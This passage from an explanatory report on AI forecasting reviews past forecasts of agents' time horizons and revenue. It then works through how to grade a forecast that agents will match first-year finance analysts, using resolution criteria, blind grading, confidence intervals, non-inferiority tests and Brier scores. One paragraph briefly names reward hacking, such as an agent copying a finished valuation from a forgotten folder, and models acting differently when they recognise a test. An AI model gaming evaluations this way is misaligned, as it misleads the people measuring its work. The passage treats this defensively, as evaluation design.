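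Within weeks she considered this much too conservative. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she explains that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. She knew that estimate was imprecise and was persuaded more by the results on individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

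Her other reason is that longer tasks are easier to split up. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before, but they can more easily divide a month-long project, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller parts. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan a project while others carried out the parts, and the project's total length would hardly matter. A colleague had therefore suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Splitting did work for the Bun translation a few months later.

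By November, her January forecast looked better than she had thought. If "about a working week" means 40 hours, the result is at her 80th percentile, only about three months of progress above her median. Her revised guess of over 100 hours is further from that result, in the other direction. However, Astra dates from September, and one more doubling by the end of December would bring the best horizon to around 80 hours, closer to her revision than to her original median. The final result also depends on METR's new suite, which contains longer tasks than the one she was forecasting.

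Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would carry out all AI research by the end of 2026, with no people needed. METR's review of Anthropic found people still in charge in October, so this almost certainly won't happen. Something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, so this outcome is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

### Benchmarks and the world

These cases suggest that forecasters underestimate AI's benchmark results and overestimate its effects in the world. The panel and Cotra underestimated test results, while *AI 2027* overestimated the public's attention to AI. The pattern is much weaker when the other predictions with known results are included, some of which come from the AI 2025 survey of forecasts for that year.

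| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI 2025 survey) | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| 80% horizon, end of 2026 (expert panel) | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (expert panel) | 14% | 33% | Too low |
| 50% horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra, January) | 24 hours | About a working week by November | Too low |
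| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| AI companies' combined revenue, 2025 (AI 2025 survey) | About half the result | | Too low |
| A company valuation of $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too early |

For 2025, the errors mostly ran the other way. Forecasters overestimated performance on a leading coding benchmark and underestimated revenue, which is a real-world effect. The underestimate of revenue continued into 2026. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualized revenue that year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI at over $40 billion in August, and Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

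Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. *AI 2027* was written by people in the first group, while an expert panel includes many people from the second. Comparing the scenario with the panel's medians can make a difference between forecasters look like a gap between benchmark results and real-world progress.

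How easily someone can check the work may explain more. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster says he had expected agents' 50% horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite, but it now seemed to be about 20 times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he estimated it was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Naam, using company records, finds a much larger gap that is growing. If either is right, a single forecast for "coding" will be too low for some assignments and too high for others in the same month.

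The evidence on real-world effects is also thin because forecasters mostly asked about quantities that are already published, such as revenue, valuations and computing power. Revenue can grow quickly while agents still need constant help, because companies pay for assistance as well as for finished assignments. None of the forecasts in the table covers how often employers will accept an agent's work compared with a junior's, so even a perfect record on them would not show whether agents match juniors on that measure.

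## How to grade a forecast of junior-level competence

Suppose a forecaster writes, "By 31 December 2027 a publicly available agent will do two-day finance assignments as well as first-year analysts." This gives four of the six things a gradable forecast must state, namely the domain, the task length, the comparison group and the date. The bank example can supply the other two, the quality bar and the supervision allowed. A senior reviewer has to accept the draft after at most an hour of corrections, and the agent gets written answers to its questions but no hints about method. The forecaster then needs a test whose result could count against the forecast.

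### Wording that can resolve only one way

*Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, recommends psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", under which someone who could see the future should be able to say definitely whether the forecast came true. The invented forecast fails this test because "publicly available" is ambiguous. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a similar example, "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which would come months apart. An agent could likewise be "available" when a company announces it, when selected customers get it, or when anyone can buy it. The forecaster might specify the last meaning.

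The deadline applies to the agent's release, so the test can run in early 2028 on a version that was on sale by 31 December. Metaculus also advises writers to plan for sources that disappear. If the developer withdraws the agent during the test, for example, the runner-up from a small trial could take its place. A forecast that relies on a published series, such as METR's time horizons, should name the version of the method, since Time Horizon 1.1 uses a larger task suite than the original.

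The word "a" is also a problem because it lets testers try many agents and report only the best. Suppose five agents each have a true success rate of 38%, and each attempts 80 tasks. If their results were independent, the best of them would score about 44% on average. Testers should use a separate set of practice tasks to choose one agent, then run only that one in the main test.

### Real assignments and real first-year analysts

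The tasks should come from work that banks gave first-year analysts, say in the second half of 2027. Testers could ask several banks for their assignment lists and time sheets, keep the assignments that took 12 to 20 hours, and draw from these at random. Drawing at random prevents testers from picking tasks that agents happen to fail or do well. Using recent assignments also reduces the risk of contamination, where a model has seen the task or its answer in training.

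Testers will have to leave out some assignments because banks refuse to share the files, and others because they depend on phone calls to a client, which testers can't reproduce. Testers should publish how many assignments they left out for each reason. If they leave out half, the result covers only half of the job.

The human baseline needs as much care as the agent's score. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, describe a study that claimed a computer program beat people at classifying images, although it had tested only one person. They advise researchers to give people and machines matching tasks, recruit people with the relevant expertise from outside the research team, pilot the test on a few of them, and report how much their results vary. For the invented forecast, analysts from several banks would each do one or two assignments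 from deals they hadn't worked on. Variation matters because an average pass rate of 45% could come from analysts who are all middling or from a mix of very strong and very weak ones.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe the resources people had during the test. An analyst who has to use an unfamiliar spreadsheet program may fail an assignment she would normally finish, and an agent may fail because its scaffold can't open a file. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a distinction between performance, or how someone does on a test, and competence, or what they are able to do. Neither failure necessarily shows a lack of competence. The agent and the junior professionals should get the same files, the tools they normally work with, and a stand-in manager who answers questions from the same fact sheet.

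Testers also have to fix the budget, because it can change who wins. METR compared agents with people at equal spending in a public contest to train a small language model faster. Agents were better value for small improvements, and people for larger ones. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the crossover for six models fell between $0 and $3,300. If 16 hours of an analyst's time cost a bank $1,600, that would be a natural cap on the agent's spending. The agent could check and redo its work any number of times within that cap and a two-day deadline, but it would submit only one version.

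### Blind grading and rules for spoiled tasks

Graders shouldn't know whether a person or an agent produced the work. In *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026), evaluators received AI-written reports without names and in random order, then scored each one separately on six dimensions chosen beforehand. A finance test could do the same with senior bankers as graders. Testers would also put all deliverables into one format, since writing style gave some models away in GDPval.

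To see whether the grading works, testers could plant a few deliverables, such as a valuation that a senior banker has checked and a copy that leaves out net debt. If graders accept both equally often, their other verdicts mean little.

Some tasks will turn out to be impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. Two reviewers who haven't seen any results should decide which tasks to remove for both the analysts and the agent. Otherwise testers will be tempted to look for faults only in the tasks that their preferred side failed.

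Graders also need a rule for reward hacking, such as an agent finding the bank's finished valuation in a forgotten folder and copying it. The simplest rule is to count this as a failure, whether an agent or an analyst does it. People who know the rule but not the grades should read the records of the agent's work. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, calls for checks on contamination, gaming, and whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. It also asks testers to publish their plan before they run anything.

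Finally, the forecast must name who decides whether it came true. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* leaves that decision to the site's administrators or an outside party, which excludes the person who wrote the question. For the invented forecast, the judge could be a panel of three people with no financial interest in AI companies or in the banks that took part. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so the panel would have to publish its verdict. If nobody pays for the study, the forecast should count as unresolved rather than false.

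### Seven points apart on 80 tasks

Suppose the test has 80 assignments. Reviewers accept 45% of the analysts' drafts and 38% of the agent's. The agent appears to be worse, but another 80 assignments might have given a different result. For two independent groups, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of tasks each group attempts. Here it is √((0.2475 + 0.2356)/80) ≈ 0.078. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 15 points. The agent could be 22 points worse than the analysts or 8 points better, so 80 tasks are too few to grade the forecast.

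The interval narrows only with the square root of the number of tasks. To get it down to 5 points either way, testers would need

n = 0.4831 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 740 tasks.

At 16 hours each, the analysts would spend nearly 12,000 hours on them, or about six years' work for one person.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct for groups of related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. Assignments from the same deal are also related, because they share files and traps. If the 80 tasks came from 20 deals, four from each, and results within a deal had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would be ±21 points instead of ±15. Using only one assignment from each deal avoids this problem.

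Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many tests are too small to rely on it. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true success rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst when success rates are near 0% or 100%. If an agent fails all 20 merger models in a test, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if no uncertainty remained. The Wilson interval, one alternative Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 16%.

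### Testing for "no worse than"

Even thousands of tasks couldn't prove that an agent and a group of analysts are exactly equal. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove they are equal, since a small enough test will usually miss one. Medical researchers face the same problem when a new drug is cheaper or gentler than the old one and only needs to work about as well. They use a non-inferiority test, which Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, describe as showing that the new treatment is "not unacceptably worse". The researchers choose the largest acceptable shortfall in advance, and the new treatment passes if even the worst end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is a smaller shortfall than that.

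Suppose the forecaster and a sceptic agree on a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The table uses invented intervals to show the five results that Schumi and Wittes distinguish, with a verdict that the forecaster and sceptic could give each one.

| Agent's success rate minus analysts', in points (95% interval) | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +2 to +14 | Better than analysts | True |
| −6 to +6 | At most 10 points worse, possibly better | True |
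| −8 to −1 | Worse, but by less than 10 points | True |
| −22 to +8 | Could be much worse or better | Undecided |
| −18 to −4 | Worse, possibly by more than 10 points | False |

The third row is the most likely to cause disagreement, because the forecast comes true even though the agent is demonstrably worse. A sceptic who can't accept that should ask for a smaller tolerance before the test.

A fixed tolerance can also make the test too easy. If analysts pass only 12% of the assignments, an agent that passes 3% is within 10 points of them. The parties could agree that the test counts only if analysts pass at least 30%.

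Schumi and Wittes warn that carelessness makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because errors tend to hide differences. If graders randomly get one verdict in four wrong, a true gap of 20 points will look like 10 on average. They also describe "biocreep", in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the previous one. If testers compared each year's agent with last year's, with the same 10-point tolerance, the standard could drop from 45% to 15% in three rounds. The comparison group should therefore always be analysts.

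*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) used a non-inferiority test to compare agents with skilled people at working out what a program does without its source code. The agents attempted two problems that people had solved in an earlier study, with the same rubric and no tools for running the program. Each problem was worth seven points, and an agent passed if the test ruled out its being more than one point worse than the best group of people. Each model attempted each problem five times, which makes the result more reliable for those two problems but provides little evidence about others.

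### What pairing saves

The calculation for 80 tasks treated the analysts' and the agent's results as unrelated, although both did the same assignments. Miller recommends subtracting one score from the other on each task and analysing the differences. Suppose both succeed on 23 tasks, both fail on 37, the analysts alone succeed on 13, and the agent alone succeeds on 7. The analysts then pass 36 and the agent 30, close to the earlier rates. Both sides had the same outcome on 60 tasks, so the difficulty of those tasks no longer adds noise to the comparison, and the interval extends about 11 points either way instead of 15.

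In this example the correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.5, which halves the variance. (Miller puts the reduction at a third in a similar example, but his figures also give a half.) With a correlation of only 0.2, the interval would extend nearly 14 points. The correlation between agents and analysts could easily be that low, because tasks that are hard for one are often easy for the other.

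Testers can use a version of Miller's sample-size formula to plan the non-inferiority test:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / (tolerance − true shortfall)².

V is the variance of the difference on a single task, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of succeeding when the agent is within the tolerance. If the agent and the analysts both truly pass 45% of tasks and the correlation is 0.5, V is about 0.25 and testers need about 195 tasks. Without pairing, they would need about 390. With only 80 paired tasks, an equally good agent would pass the test less than half the time. If the agent is truly 7 points worse, showing that it is within 10 takes about 2,100 tasks, because its shortfall is only 3 points smaller than the tolerance.

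Two hundred paired tasks would therefore be a sensible size, and would require about 3,200 hours of analysts' work. If the results were again 45% and 38%, the interval would run from −13.8 to −0.2 points, and the forecast would be graded false. Because the upper end is so close to zero, another way of computing the interval might change the grade to "undecided", so the forecaster and the sceptic should agree on the method in advance.

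Running the agent several times on each task and averaging the results would help too, and it costs much less than hiring more analysts. The gain is limited because an agent's results on the same task tend to be similar. If an agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third and has even odds on the rest, repeated runs can remove at most a third of the variance in its score.

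### Is the date plausible?

Nobody has to wait until 2028 to ask whether the forecast is reasonable. A quick check is to count how many times a time horizon must double to reach two working days, or 16 hours:

doublings = log₂(target / current horizon).

Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. Reaching 16 hours would take log₂(16 / 3.1) ≈ 2.4 doublings. That is a little over 9 months if horizons double every four months, or about 17 months if they double every seven. At either rate, the horizon would reach 16 hours before the end of 2027.

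Workplace results are much less encouraging. Benchmark-based estimates of the horizon were 33 times as long as the one Naam calculated from OpenAI's records. Closing a gap of that size takes about five more doublings (log₂ 33 ≈ 5), or 20 to 35 months. The table also starts directly from OpenAI's records for October 2026.

| Starting point | Doublings to 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
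|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 80% success: 3.1 hours | 2.4 | February 2027 | September 2027 |
| The same, with a 33-fold gap | 7.4 | October 2028 | September 2030 |
| OpenAI's records, 80% success: 16 minutes | 5.9 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| OpenAI's records, 50% success: 2.2 hours | 2.9 | September 2027 | June 2028 |

The two middle rows agree closely, but they aren't independent, because the 33-fold gap comes from the same 16 minutes.

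The last row may be the most relevant, because the agent only has to do about as well as analysts, who succeed 45% of the time in the invented test. On METR's own tasks, the best 50% horizon had reached 16 hours by May 2026. Going by OpenAI's records, agents would match the analysts between autumn 2027 and summer 2028, a range that includes the forecast's deadline. The date therefore depends as much on whether analysts pass 45% or 80% of their assignments as on the doubling time.

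All these dates assume that agents keep improving at a constant rate. METR's review of Anthropic found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which would make the dates too late if horizons elsewhere also started growing faster. According to Infobae, METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the review.

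The second row also assumes that the gap between benchmarks and workplaces stays constant. Naam argues that it is growing every month, which would make the dates too early. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's records, the 80% horizon rose by only about 30% in seven months. At that pace, it would take roughly nine years to reach 16 hours. That figure is shaky, but it shows that the dates depend heavily on this assumption.

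The arithmetic also relies on research and software tasks to predict performance in finance. A bank could check this by giving the newest agent the same 40 past assignments every few months. Forty tasks are too few to settle whether the forecast is right, but the trend across several agents would be better evidence about finance than a time horizon measured on programming tasks.

### Scoring the forecasters

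Suppose one forecaster gives the invented forecast a 70% chance and another gives it 20%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Stated probability | Score if the forecast is true | Score if it is false |
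|---|---|---|
| 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

Squaring the difference rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% expects a score of 0.16 if she says 20%, and 0.41 if she says 70% (0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.49). Reporting a chance higher or lower than she believes makes her expected score worse. If the panel's verdict is "undecided", neither forecaster gets a score.

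A single result can't show which forecaster is better. Even if 20% is exactly the right probability, the forecast comes true one time in five, and the forecaster who said 20% then gets a worse Brier score (0.64) than the one who said 70% (0.09). A true outcome is 3.5 times as likely under the 70% estimate as under the 20% one, and a false outcome is about 2.7 times as likely under the 20% estimate. Either result should shift a reader's opinion somewhat, but someone who already had good reason to trust one forecaster shouldn't switch to the other because of it.

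Metaculus instead builds up forecasters' records over many predictions. If the two disagreed in the same way on ten unrelated questions, and the true probability was 20% each time, the worse forecaster would score better only about 3% of the time. But forecasts about agents are rarely unrelated. If a new training method made agents much more reliable in 2027, predictions about finance, law and software would probably come true together, and ten correct predictions would be little better evidence of skill than one.
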